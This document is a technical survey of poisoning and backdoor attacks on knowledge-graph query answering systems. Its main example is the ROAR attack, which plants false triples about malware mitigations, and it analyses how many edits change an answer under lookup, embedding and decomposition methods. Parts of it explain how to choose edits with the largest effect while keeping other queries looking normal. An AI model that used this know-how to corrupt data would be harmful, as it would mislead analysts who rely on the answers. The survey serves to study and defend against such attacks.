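# Adversarial changes to knowledge graphs used for multi-hop and complex logical query answering

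## Complex queries over a knowledge graph and how they are attacked

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things, called entities. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. For example, the triple (DDoS, launch-by, Mirai) records that the malware Mirai launches distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. Freebase and Wikidata hold general knowledge, while other graphs cover drugs and diseases, or software flaws and the malware that exploits them. Many questions can only be answered by combining several triples. Since about 2018, researchers have built neural systems that answer such questions even when some of the triples are missing.

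Anyone who can add false triples to the graph or remove true ones may be able to change the answers. Researchers call this poisoning, and most work on it concerns predicting single links. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) is the first systematic study of poisoning for questions that join several links. It presents an attack named ROAR that picks a small set of false facts to plant. In the paper's opening example, a security analyst who has seen suspicious activity asks a search system "how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks?" BusyBox is a bundle of small Unix tools that runs on many routers and cameras.

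### A query as a small graph

The analyst's question names two entities, BusyBox and DDoS. These are its anchors, the known points from which a search can start. The malware has no name in the question. It is an intermediate variable, an unknown entity that the search must pass through on the way to the answer. The mitigation is the target variable, the unknown that the analyst wants back. As a drawing, the question has two branches that meet at the malware, and one further hop:

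```
BusyBox --target-by--+
                     +--> malware? --mitigate-by--> mitigation?
DDoS ----launch-by---+
```

In logical notation the answer is every entity m for which

∃v : target-by(BusyBox, v) ∧ launch-by(DDoS, v) ∧ mitigate-by(v, m)

where ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". A single piece of malware v has to satisfy all three conditions. If one program targets BusyBox and a different one launches DDoS attacks, the query has no answer.

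A complex query joins several triples through unknown entities. The standard names for query shapes come from *Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020). In these names, p stands for a projection, which is one hop along a relation, and i stands for an intersection, where branches meet.

| Label | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | one hop | Which malware targets BusyBox? |
| 2p | a chain of two hops | What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox? |
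| 3p | a chain of three hops | Who publishes the mitigations for the malware that targets BusyBox? |
| 2i | two branches meet at the answer | Which malware targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks? |
| 3i | three branches meet at the answer | Which malware targets BusyBox, launches DDoS attacks and steals passwords? |
| ip | branches meet, then one more hop | What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks? |
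| pi | a two-hop branch and a one-hop branch meet at the answer | Which measure mitigates malware that targets BusyBox and also appears in a certain vendor's manual? |

The running example is therefore an ip query. A 1p query is the same task as link prediction, in which a system ranks candidates for one missing end of a triple. Ren and colleagues also tested two shapes with "or" (2u and up), and later benchmarks added negation, for a total of 14 types. *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) had already defined a valid query as one whose arrows never form a loop, start only at anchors and end only at the target. Most systems since have kept to that rule.

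### Missing facts, easy answers and hard answers

Real knowledge graphs are missing many facts. *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) cites figures showing that Freebase lists more than 3 million people but gives a nationality for only 25% of them and parents for only 6%. Wikidata has a birthplace for half of its artists. In computer security, new gaps appear daily because new malware appears before anyone has documented what it does.

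Ordinary database engines treat every absent fact as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. *One Model, Any Conjunctive Query* (Olejniczak, Galkin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the observed graph G from an ideal graph G̃ that contains every true fact about the same entities. An answer is easy if the query holds for it in G, so that a search of the stored triples can find it, and hard if the query holds for it only in G̃.

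Suppose that resetting the device's credentials is the right mitigation for Mirai. "Credential reset" is an easy answer if the graph stores all three triples on the path to it. It becomes a hard answer if (DDoS, launch-by, Mirai) is missing and no other malware in the graph leads to it. A hard answer requires at least one predicted link, but the graph may store the others.

No one has a complete knowledge graph, so researchers treat an existing graph as complete and hide some of its triples. Ren and colleagues built three nested graphs, the smallest for training, a larger one for tuning and the largest for testing. They scored their system only on hard answers, meaning those that depend on a hidden triple. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (2023) follows the same rule, as does most of the field. Published accuracy figures therefore usually exclude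 easy answers, which can be found without hidden triples.

Complex queries also tend to have many more answers than single-link queries. In Ren and colleagues' test queries for FB15k, a benchmark of 14,951 entities from Freebase, 1p queries averaged about 11 answers and ip queries about 594.

### Three ways of answering

Exact execution looks up only stored triples. It needs two set operations. Projection replaces a set of entities with everything that one relation leads to, and intersection keeps the entities that several sets share. For example, a small graph might link BusyBox to two pieces of malware, Mirai and Brickerbot, and link DDoS only to Mirai. Projection from BusyBox gives {Mirai, Brickerbot}, projection from DDoS gives {Mirai}, and their intersection is {Mirai}. Another projection, along mitigate-by, gives {credential reset}. Anyone can check the result by hand, but search time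 can grow exponentially with query size, and a missing triple on the only route to an answer removes that answer. For that reason, Kharbanda, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *InductWave*, call query languages such as SPARQL inadequate for incomplete or noisy data.

Query embedding avoids the lookup by placing entities in a vector space and turning the whole query into a point or region near its answers. GQE, the 2018 system of Hamilton and colleagues, gives every entity a vector, which is a list of numbers. To follow a relation, it multiplies the current vector by a matrix learned for that relation. Where branches meet, a small neural network processes each branch's vector and merges the results into one. For the analyst's question, GQE would start at the vectors for BusyBox and DDoS, apply one matrix to each, merge the two, apply the matrix for mitigate-by, and rank all entities by how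 closely the direction of their vectors matches that of the result. Query2Box, the 2020 system of Ren and colleagues, replaced the point with a box because a query usually has several answers and a point represents a set badly. Each anchor starts as a box of size zero, each hop moves and enlarges the box, and each intersection yields a smaller box. Entities inside or close to the final box rank highest. On three benchmarks, Query2Box put correct answers in the top three 15% to 25% more often than GQE did.

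*Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues, 2020) presented CQD, a query decomposition method that uses an ordinary link predictor to score each link of the query separately, then combines the scores with a fuzzy form of "and". At an intermediate variable, it continues with only the k most likely entities. In the running example, it would keep a short list of likely malware and then look for the mitigations that best fit some entry on the list. An analyst can read that list afterwards, and neither GQE nor Query2Box offers this as directly. CQD needed training only on single links, whereas Query2Box used about 1.2 million training queries on one benchmark. CQD still improved the top-three score by 8% to 40% in relative terms across the graphs tested.

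Newer systems have superseded GQE, Query2Box and CQD, though new papers still use them as baselines. One line of successors extends CQD's idea. *Similarity-Constrained Reweighting for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes their common design, in which the system gives every entity in the graph a score between 0 and 1 for each variable and passes all the scores to the next step. The paper uses three such systems, QTO, GNN-QE and UltraQuery, as its base models. QTO finds the best combination of links exactly, whereas CQD only searches for a good one. GNN-QE passes messages along the graph's edges when a query arrives, so it can handle entities that were not in its training data, and UltraQuery can work on an entirely new graph. InductWave belongs to the same family and needs less memory, so it can run on graphs with millions of entities.

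*Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries with Multiple Free Variables* (Fei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) extends query answering to queries whose answers are pairs or triplets, such as a known fraudster and someone who traded with that person.

Large language models are also used to answer complex queries. In *ROG*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a query into single steps, fetch the triples around the entities in each step and have a language model name the entities that fit. On ip queries over FB15k, they report a mean reciprocal rank of 62.0%, against 54.4% for CQD and 41.8% for GQE. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) combines a language model with a link predictor that fills gaps in the chain.

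Some doubt remains about how much the neural part contributes. Query relaxation, a much older technique, loosens a condition that the graph cannot meet. For example, it would replace "launches DDoS attacks" with "launches some attack" and rank the results by how well they fit the original question. *Counting Still Counts* (2025) points out that nobody had systematically checked whether neural systems find any answers that query relaxation misses.

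Xi and colleagues attacked the embedding systems Query2Box, GQE and KG2E, the last of which represents entities as Gaussian distributions. Newer alternatives to all three existed by 2023, and the attack results may not apply to systems that read the graph again for each query.

### Scoring a ranked list

Embedding and decomposition systems rank every entity by likelihood, so researchers measure how high the right answer ranks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the right answer's rank. HIT@5 is the share of queries with the right answer in the top five.

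Suppose a system answers three queries and ranks the right answer first, fourth and tenth. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.25 and 0.1, so MRR is 1.35 / 3 = 0.45. Two of the three answers are in the top five, so HIT@5 is 2/3, or about 0.67. A fall from first place to second lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, about as much as a fall from second place to the very bottom. HIT@5 changes only when an answer moves into or out of the top five.

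When a query has several right answers, Ren and colleagues rank each one against only the wrong answers. They average the results within each query and then across queries, so a query with 600 answers counts no more than a query with one.

Before any attack, the systems that Xi and colleagues trained scored an MRR of 0.95 and a HIT@5 of 0.99 on mitigation queries over a graph of cyber threats. On Freebase the figures were 0.56 and 0.70.

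In attack experiments, the meaning of a high score depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, researchers track the rank of that answer, and a high MRR means a successful attack. For example, if the wrong answer ranked 50th, 20th and 100th for the three queries before the attack, its MRR would be about 0.03 and its HIT@5 would be zero. If false triples moved it to 1st, 4th and 10th, its MRR would rise to 0.45 and its HIT@5 to 0.67. If the attacker only wants the system to be wrong, researchers track the true answer, and a drop in its scores means a successful attack.

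### What the attacker chooses

An attacker can add, delete or alter triples, where an alteration is a deletion plus an addition. Adding is usually easier. Security graphs take in threat reports from blogs and news sites, so a fabricated report may be enough to add a false triple, whereas deleting one generally requires access to the graph or one of its sources. Xi and colleagues argue that even carefully curated medical graphs are vulnerable, because curators turn to third-party data as the graphs grow. ROAR only adds triples, while earlier attacks on link prediction also deleted them.

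Researchers also give the attacker a budget, the maximum number of triples it can change, because adding many strange facts would attract attention.

In this literature, the goal of a backdoor attack is to make every query that contains a trigger pattern return a target answer. The attacker chooses both the pattern, which is a fragment of a query, and the answer. In the example that Xi and colleagues give, the trigger is the path from BusyBox through an unknown malware to a mitigation, and the target answer is "credential reset". The analyst with the DDoS question would notice nothing wrong, because resetting credentials does help against Mirai. A colleague who asks about malware that targets BusyBox and launches permanent denial-of-service attacks, which wreck the device itself, would get the same answer because the query contains the same trigger. But that malware is Brickerbot, and a credential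 reset is useless against it.

In what Xi and colleagues call a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a set of queries and tries to make the system answer them incorrectly, with any wrong answer sufficing. "Targeted" refers to the choice of queries. The name can be confusing because in most machine-learning security research, a targeted attack forces a particular output, which is what Xi and colleagues' backdoor attack does.

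How much the attacker knows affects every result. Xi and colleagues separate knowledge of the graph, the model and the queries, each of which can be full, partial or absent. An attacker with partial knowledge builds a surrogate, an approximate copy of the graph and the model, and tests candidate triples on it. In their default experiments, the surrogate graph shares 70% of the real graph's facts for cyber threats and 50% elsewhere. The attacker also knows what kind of embedding the victim uses, such as boxes, but not its exact network, its training queries or the questions users will ask. This assumption is fairly generous, but plausible where the graph draws on public sources. Xi and colleagues also sketch, but do not test, a way for an attacker who starts with nothing to copy part of the graph through its public search interface, one entity and one relation at a time.

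Xi and colleagues also study an attack that leaves the graph unchanged, which they call "query misguiding". A malware author can make a program show extra behaviour so that the analyst adds a misleading condition to the query. One version of ROAR combines this attack with false triples. Only the results for the version that uses false triples alone show the effect of changing the graph by itself.

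Both kinds of attack must leave other queries unharmed, because engineers will soon investigate a search system that suddenly gives absurd answers to everyone. Xi and colleagues therefore include accuracy on non-target queries in ROAR's objective, and they report the loss of MRR and HIT@5 on those queries alongside the gains on the target ones.

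## What one changed edge does when queries are executed exactly

When queries are executed exactly, the stored triples determine every answer, so the effect of a single false or missing triple can be worked out on paper. Most of the theory comes from database researchers, who wanted to explain surprising query results and measure how much an answer depends on any one record.

### Added facts only add answers

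*A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) defines a witness as a choice of values for a query's unknowns that makes the query true in the database. For the analyst's question about BusyBox and DDoS attacks, "the malware is Mirai and the mitigation is credential reset" is a witness because the graph stores all three triples it needs. An entity is an answer as long as it has at least one witness.

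A query built only from "and", "or" and "there exists" is monotone. Adding a triple can create answers but never remove one, because every existing witness stays in place. Deleting a triple can only remove answers, because it can break witnesses but never create one.

This limits what an attack such as ROAR, which only adds triples, could do to a lookup system. The analyst would still see "credential reset" however many false triples the attacker added. The attacker could only add wrong mitigations to the results, and since exact execution returns an unranked set, the analyst would have to choose among them. To replace a true answer with a false one, the attacker would also have to delete triples.

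Negation breaks the rule, because adding a triple can remove an answer and deleting one can add an answer. Consider the query for malware that targets BusyBox and does not launch DDoS attacks. In the small graph used earlier, where BusyBox leads to Mirai and Brickerbot and DDoS leads only to Mirai, the answer is Brickerbot. Adding the false triple (DDoS, launch-by, Brickerbot) removes Brickerbot from the answers. Deleting the true triple (DDoS, launch-by, Mirai) adds Mirai. Superlatives behave the same way because they contain a hidden negation. "The newest malware that targets BusyBox" means that no newer malware targets it, so adding one invented program that targets BusyBox and has a later date replaces the true answer.

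### How far one false edge reaches along a chain

Take a chain of k hops along relations r₁ to rₖ, and suppose an attacker adds one false edge (h, rᵢ, t) at hop i. Every path that avoids this edge existed before, so any new pair of anchor and answer must depend on a path through it. Such a path starts with a route of i − 1 hops from an anchor to h, crosses the false edge, and ends with a route of k − i hops from t to an answer. Hence

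new pairs ≤ (anchors that reach h in i − 1 hops) × (answers reachable from t in k − i hops)

The first factor is the edge's fan-in and the second is its fan-out. The fan-in is 1 at the first hop, where h is the anchor, and the fan-out is 1 at the last hop, where t is the answer. A 1p query has only one hop, so both factors are 1 and a false edge creates exactly one wrong pair.

Suppose now that k = 3 and that at every hop each entity has four neighbours going forward and two going backward.

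| Hop of the false edge | Fan-in | Fan-out | Most wrong pairs, all anchors | Most wrong answers, one anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the anchor reaches h; otherwise the edge does not change its answers. The true count can also be lower than the bound, because the graph may already connect some of these pairs by another route. If the chain uses the same relation at two hops, the false edge can be used at both, and the total bound is the sum of the bounds for the two hops, computed on the changed graph.

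The first hop has the highest bound in this example only because each entity has more forward neighbours than backward ones. With two forward and four backward neighbours, the bounds over all anchors become 4, 8 and 16 for the first, second and third hops, so the last hop has the highest. If an attacker cares about only one anchor, the number of backward neighbours doesn't matter, and in a graph this regular an earlier edge always has a higher bound. Experiments are needed to show whether trained systems follow the same pattern.

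A longer chain raises the number of wrong answers more than their share. In the example, one anchor has up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 correct answers, so the 16 wrong ones from a false first-hop edge make up a fifth of the list. A 1p query in the same graph has four correct answers, and one false edge adds one wrong answer, which is also a fifth of the list. A false edge at the second hop adds only 4 wrong answers to the 64, and one at the third hop adds only 1.

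Real graphs are far less regular, which favours the attacker. Tao, He and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Local Sensitivities of Counting Queries with Joins*, state the same product rule for chains of database tables. They needed the largest change that any one record could cause for use in differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular record was in the data. In their four-table example, two paths lead into one record and two lead out of it, so removing it destroys 2 × 2 = 4 results and inserting it would create four. They count paths, so the number of distinct anchor-answer pairs is smaller where several paths join the same pair.

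The attacker can choose the two ends of a false edge separately. For a chain query, the attacker only needs to count the paths into every possible head and out of every possible tail, then join the head with the most paths in to the tail with the most paths out. If 100 anchors reach some entity after one hop and another entity leads to 50 answers, a single false edge between them at hop 2 creates up to 5,000 wrong pairs, whatever the average in the graph. Deletion is more limited because the edge must already exist. In another example from Tao and colleagues, a query over four tables returns a single result, so deleting a record can remove at most one result, but adding one well-chosen record creates four more.

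Finding the worst record is NP-hard when the query can grow, even for queries without cycles. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, or time that grows as a fixed power of the input's size. For chains, Tao and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm, so an attacker who knows the graph can find the best false edge quickly.

### Entering an intersection

Intersections reduce this fan-out, because an entity that enters through one branch must also satisfy the others. Suppose the attacker wants a query for malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks to return Emotet, a banking trojan that the graph links to neither anchor. Adding the false triple (BusyBox, target-by, Emotet) does not change the answers by itself, since Emotet still fails the DDoS condition. The attacker must also add (DDoS, launch-by, Emotet). An entity unrelated to any of the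 anchors needs one false edge per branch, so two for a 2i query and three for a 3i query. An entity that already satisfies a branch needs fewer. Brickerbot already satisfies the BusyBox condition, so it needs only one false edge, from DDoS.

The analyst's question has one more hop after the intersection, and the intersection does not protect that hop. If the attacker adds a false edge that lists a useless measure as a mitigation for Mirai, the measure becomes an answer, because Mirai has already met both conditions. A single edge added after the intersection bypasses every branch, however many there are. But this also makes the attack easier to notice, because the useless measure will appear for anyone who asks how to mitigate Mirai.

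The same reasoning gives the number of false edges needed for the backdoor attack described earlier, which aims to make every question about mitigating malware that targets BusyBox return "credential reset". Under exact execution, the attacker can add a "credential reset" edge to each piece of malware that BusyBox leads to and that lacks one. In the small graph, only Brickerbot lacks one, so a single false triple is enough, whatever further condition the analyst adds. The query would still return any true mitigation for Brickerbot in the graph as well.

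Adding an answer requires at most one false triple per condition, since a witness needs only one triple for each. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) studies the related problem of explaining why an expected answer is missing. It starts from a list of facts that could have been in the database and measures how much the absence of each one matters. The paper shows that, for a fixed query made of "and" and "there exists", this measure can always be computed in polynomial time, whereas computing the same measure for an answer that is present can be NP-hard.

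### What it takes to delete an answer

The resilience of a true yes-or-no query is the smallest number of facts whose deletion makes it false. It applies to a single answer once that answer is written into the query, as in "Is credential reset a mitigation for malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks?" Freire and colleagues relate resilience to source side-effects, which are the facts someone has to delete to remove a chosen answer, and view side-effects, which are the other answers that disappear with it.

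Their first example uses three tables. R holds (1, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 3), which they name r1, r2 and r3. S holds (3, 5, 7), (3, 6, 7) and (4, 5, 7), named s1, s2 and s3. T holds only t1, the pair (7, 9). The query is for all pairs (x, u) such that

∃y, z, w : R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z, w) ∧ T(w, u)

As a drawing, with the middle column of S left out, the data look like this:

```
1 --r1--> 3 --s1--> 7 --t1--> 9
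          3 --s2--> 7
1 --r2--> 4 --s3--> 7
2 --r3--> 3
```

The answers are (1, 9) and (2, 9). The first has three witnesses, two through entity 3 and one through entity 4. The second has two, both through entity 3.

Suppose someone wants to remove (1, 9). Every route to 9 uses t1, so deleting t1 is enough and the resilience of this answer is 1. But this also removes (2, 9), a view side-effect of one. Deleting r1 and r2, the only facts that lead out of 1, takes two deletions but leaves (2, 9) untouched. An attacker with a tight budget would delete t1, while one who wants other queries to look normal would delete r1 and r2. The two limits that Xi and colleagues set their attacker, on budget and on harm to other queries, would favor different deletions here.

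A related measure, responsibility, scores each fact. Meliou and colleagues define it as 1 / (1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other facts that one must delete before the answer depends entirely on that fact. In the example, t1 has a score of 1 because (1, 9) already depends on it with no other facts deleted. The fact s1 has a score of 1/3 because the answer depends on it only after s2 and s3 are deleted. Freire and colleagues note that adding more facts in S that lead to 7 would lower the score of s1 further. The added facts would not protect the answer, because deleting t1 alone would still remove it.

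For the standard query shapes, the smallest deletion follows directly from the definition, provided that all the relations in the query differ:

| Shape | Fewest deletions that remove one chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1p, 2i, 3i | 1 |
| pi | 1, on the one-hop branch |
| 2p, ip | the number of intermediate entities that connect the anchors to the answer |
| 3p | the size of a minimum cut between the anchor and the answer |

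It is therefore harder to add an answer to an intersection query than to remove one. An answer to a 3i query needs three facts, and deleting any one of them removes it. Removing an answer to an ip query can be harder because several entities may fill the intermediate variable. If five pieces of malware all target BusyBox, launch DDoS attacks and can be mitigated by a credential reset, an attacker has to delete at least one edge for each of the five to remove "credential reset". In the small graph only Mirai meets all three conditions, so one deletion is enough.

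### When the smallest deletion is hard to find

A minimum cut is the smallest set of pipes whose closure stops all flow from a source to a drain. A chain becomes such a network when each unknown is drawn as a column of points, with the source on the left and the drain on the right, and each stored fact becomes a pipe of capacity one. The routes from source to drain then correspond exactly to the witnesses. The smallest set of facts that breaks all witnesses is therefore a minimum cut, which standard algorithms find in polynomial time. The method works for any query that repeats no relation and whose conditions can be arranged in a line so that each unknown occurs only in neighbouring conditions. Freire and colleagues call such queries linear.

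In *The Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility for Self-Join-Free Conjunctive Queries*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues illustrate this with a computer science department that wants to retire a server named yoda. A log shows that Alice uses the server for incoming mail, outgoing mail and database access, while Bob and Charlie use it only for database access. The query is whether anyone still uses yoda, and it has five witnesses, one for each person and use. Deleting two records, Alice's user entry and the entry for database requests, removes all five. One deletion is not enough, because the witnesses for Alice's incoming mail and Bob's database access share no record.

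Some queries cannot be arranged in a line. Freire and colleagues trace the difficulty to a structure they call a triad. A triad is three conditions, all open to deletion, in which any two are connected through shared unknowns that do not appear in the third. The simplest case is the triangle R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x). They show how to turn any formula of 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, into a database whose smallest deletion set has a certain size exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for the triangle would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. They then extend the result to every query with a triad.

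A triad can also appear in a question without any loop. Suppose an analyst wants mitigations for malware that uses some tool from a given country, exploits some flaw in a given product and contacts some server at a given host. Three two-hop branches meet at an unnamed piece of malware, and one more hop leads to the mitigation. To remove a mitigation from the answers, an attacker has to disable every piece of malware that leads to it by cutting off its tool, its flaw or its server. Cutting off one tool may disable many pieces of malware at once, so the best choice for one depends on the choices for all the others. With only two branches, the conditions would form a line from country to malware to product, and a minimum cut would find the best set of deletions. A third branch does not fit in that line, so the same method does not apply.

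Some queries that appear to contain a triad are still easy. If the triangle query has an additional condition A(x), deleting one fact from A does at least as much as deleting any fact from R or T with the same x. The attacker can then ignore R and T, which makes the problem easy. For queries that use each relation only once, Freire and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete if a triad remains after this simplification and solvable in polynomial time otherwise. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Freire and colleagues also corrected an error in the 2010 classification of responsibility by Meliou and colleagues.

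Chains that repeat a relation, such as "parent of a parent", are harder to analyse. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two-hop query R(x, y), R(y, z) is already NP-complete. The minimum cut fails because one fact can be the first hop of one witness and the second hop of another, as R(2, 3) is when the facts are R(1, 2), R(2, 3) and R(3, 3). The network would need two pipes for that fact, although removing it is only one deletion. Triads still make a query hard when relations repeat, but they are no longer the only cause. The paper fully separates easy from hard cases only where a single relation occurs exactly twice and no relation links more than two entities.

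*Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (Amarilli, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to queries that allow several alternative chains, or chains of any length. For a finite list of chains with redundant ones removed, the problem is NP-hard if any chain repeats a relation. Two chains that are each easy alone can also be hard together, as with "a, then x, then b" or "c, then x, then d", where both pass through relation x. All the easy cases found in the paper reduce to network flow.

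In *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries*, Bodirsky and Semanišinová (2026) study graphs with only one type of directed edge, such as citation networks. They prove that on these graphs, the resilience problem for every query made of "and", "or" and "there exists" is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. Their setting allows several copies of the same edge, and removing each copy counts as a separate deletion. The general conjecture is still open for graphs with many relations.

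These results apply only in part to the queries in attack experiments. Amarilli and colleagues, like Bodirsky and Semanišinová, ask how to destroy every match in the graph, whereas an attacker usually wants to remove one answer for given anchors. Amarilli and colleagues leave the attacker's version open for chains. They suspect that the two-hop case with a repeated relation becomes easy once both ends are fixed and that longer chains may stay hard. When no relation repeats, all seven standard query shapes are easy, because fixing the anchors and the answer leaves at most two unknowns, and Freire and colleagues note that a hard query of this kind needs at least three.

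Computational hardness also gives little protection in practice, because it concerns finding the smallest set of deletions in the worst case, and an attacker only needs a set that fits the budget. A defender who wants to guarantee that no ten deletions can remove an answer has the harder task, because the guarantee must cover every set of ten.

### What lookup leaves out

All of this assumes that the system looks up facts and predicts nothing. A hard answer has no witness among the stored triples, so there is nothing to delete and its resilience is zero. Resilience therefore describes only easy answers, which most published accuracy figures leave out.

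The guarantees also no longer hold when answers are predicted. If someone deletes (DDoS, launch-by, Mirai), a good link predictor may restore the link and keep "credential reset" as an answer. A false triple with no path to the question can alter the training of a model that embeds the whole graph, although it cannot affect a lookup. Monotonicity fails as well, because a wrong answer that rises in a ranked list can push a true one down. An attacker who only adds facts can therefore still push the right mitigation out of the top five.

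## How a changed edge reaches an answer computed from embeddings

A false triple can affect a computed answer in two ways. It can change the parameters a model learns in training, or the system can read it as a stored edge when answering a query. GQE, Query2Box and CQD are vulnerable only in the first way, so a false triple has no effect until someone retrains the model. Several newer systems also read the graph for every query, so a false triple can affect their answers immediately.

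### What training on a false triple moves

Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, showed that lookup and embedding can be the same calculation. As in GQE, each entity has a vector x and each relation r a matrix W_r. The score of t as the answer to a chain of hops from s is then

x_s · W_r₁ · W_r₂ · … · W_rₖ · x_tᵀ

If every entity has its own coordinate, and each matrix holds a 1 for a stored triple and a 0 elsewhere, this score equals the number of stored paths from s to t. An embedding model uses far fewer coordinates than there are entities, so entities share coordinates, and a change made for one also affects others.

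Suppose an attacker plants (BusyBox, target-by, Emotet). Training tries to raise the score of that triple. One small training step of size η changes the matrix for target-by, and as a result the point that any entity u reaches after a target-by hop moves by

η (x_u · x_BusyBox) x_Emotet

The bracket measures how similar u is to BusyBox. If the vectors have length one, the step moves BusyBox's own point towards Emotet by η and the point of a tool kit with similarity 0.8 by 0.8η, while the point of an entity with similarity zero does not move. The step also changes the vectors of BusyBox and Emotet, which affects every query that involves either.

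The model computes the next hop from the shifted point. If the query then asks for mitigations, the model multiplies the displacement by the matrix for mitigate-by, which turns a shift towards Emotet into a shift towards whatever mitigates Emotet. A planted fact about one hop therefore changes the answer to the next, even though the attacker added no false triple about mitigations.

Intersections reduce the shift but do not block it. Query2Box places the centre of a merged box at a weighted average of the branches' centres. If the branches are weighted equally, shifting one branch's centre moves the merged centre half as far with two branches and a third as far with three. An entity that fails one condition can still be returned as an answer if it ends up close enough to the merged box, whereas exact execution would exclude it.

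All this follows from the equations for a single training step, which give the direction in which the false triple first moves the vectors but don't determine their final values. Training takes many steps, and thousands of true triples also change the same matrix. The false triple can also stop affecting training, because in Guu and colleagues' method a triple has no effect once it outscores the wrong candidates by a fixed margin. ROAR searches for false triples that would move the vectors in a direction useful to the attacker, and Xi and colleagues evaluated it by the rankings after retraining.

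### One raised link in a product or a minimum

In query decomposition, the false triple raises the score of one link. Arakelyan and colleagues combine link scores by multiplying them or by taking the smallest. The scores below are invented for illustration. In the two-hop query, BusyBox leads to a piece of malware with a score of 0.9, and the malware leads to a true mitigation with a score of 0.8 and to a useless one with a score of 0.05. The attacker raises the 0.05 to 0.85. In the intersection query, the true answer scores 0.8 on each of the three branches and the false answer scores 0.1 on each. The attacker raises one of the false answer's scores to 0.85.

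| Query and rule | True answer | False answer before | False answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops, product | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 |
| Two hops, minimum | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Three branches, product | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.1³ = 0.001 | 0.85 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0085 |
| Three branches, minimum | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Raising the score of one link flips the two-hop ranking under either rule, but not the intersection ranking. The difference comes from the links that the attacker does not change. Under the product, a false answer outranks the true answer when the score of its raised link exceeds S / B, where S is the true answer's total score and B is the product of the scores of the false answer's other links. That threshold is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 for the two-hop query and 0.512 / 0.01 = 51.2 for the intersection. No score can exceed 1, so one raised link can pass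 only the two-hop threshold.

An intersection is protected by the number of branches on which the false answer scores poorly, not by the total number of branches. If the false answer already scored 0.8 on two branches, the threshold on the third would be 0.8, and one planted triple could be enough. An entity that is weak on all three branches needs three raised links, and raising each to 0.85 gives a score of 0.85³ = 0.614. This is a graded version of the rule for exact execution, which requires one false edge per unmet condition.

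A link predictor's scores for different relations may lie on different scales, which complicates taking the minimum. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* illustrates this with a query for Germans who produced the music for the film Constantine. In its example, the scores for nationality are always lower than those for producing the music, so the minimum depends only on nationality. A false triple about nationality could then decide the answer, while one about music production would have no effect. The paper's remedy is a small learned adjustment that rescales each link's score.

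The product does somewhat better than the minimum on ordinary accuracy. *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors* (Yin, Wang and Song, 2023) tests both rules in its system, FIT, on standard queries over FB15k-237, a harder version of the FB15k benchmark. The average MRR was 23.1% with the product and 21.9% with the minimum. The paper does not compare the rules on a graph with planted facts.

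Whether a planted triple raises a link's score from 0.05 to 0.85 depends on training. *Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2022), which introduced QTO, gives a rough guide by reporting how often CQD ranks an answer first when every fact it needs is already stored. For single links, CQD did so 78% of the time, so even genuine training facts do not always rank first. False facts may rank first less often because they fit the surrounding pattern less well, unless the attacker chooses them to fit.

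### Why an added fact can displace a true answer

Products and minimums are monotone, so raising one link's score never lowers the combined score. Adding a fact can still lower a true answer's rank, for three reasons.

The output is a ranking, so a changed edge can lower an answer's rank without changing its score. In the two-hop example, the true mitigation keeps its score of 0.72 but drops from first place to second.

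The short list that CQD keeps at each intermediate variable can do more harm, because it can lower the true answer's own score. Suppose the list holds two entries, and the candidates for malware that targets BusyBox are Mirai at 0.9, Brickerbot at 0.7 and Emotet at 0.05. Reinstalling the firmware is a true mitigation for Brickerbot, with a link score of 0.9, so its total is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If a planted triple lifts Emotet to 0.85, Emotet replaces Brickerbot on the list. "Reinstall the firmware" can then be reached only through malware it does not help against. If its link to Mirai scores 0.02, its total falls to 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, although no link on the true route has changed.

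Bai and colleagues point out that such a list cuts off valid entities whenever there are more of them than it can hold, even without an attacker. On their test with fully stored facts, CQD ranked the answer first for 53% of 2p queries, 38% of 3p queries and 21% of ip queries. They attribute CQD's losses to this approximate search. But CQD also ranked the answer first for only 55% of 2i queries and 47% of 3i queries. Those shapes have no intermediate variable and so don't use a short list, which means part of the loss must come from the link scores.

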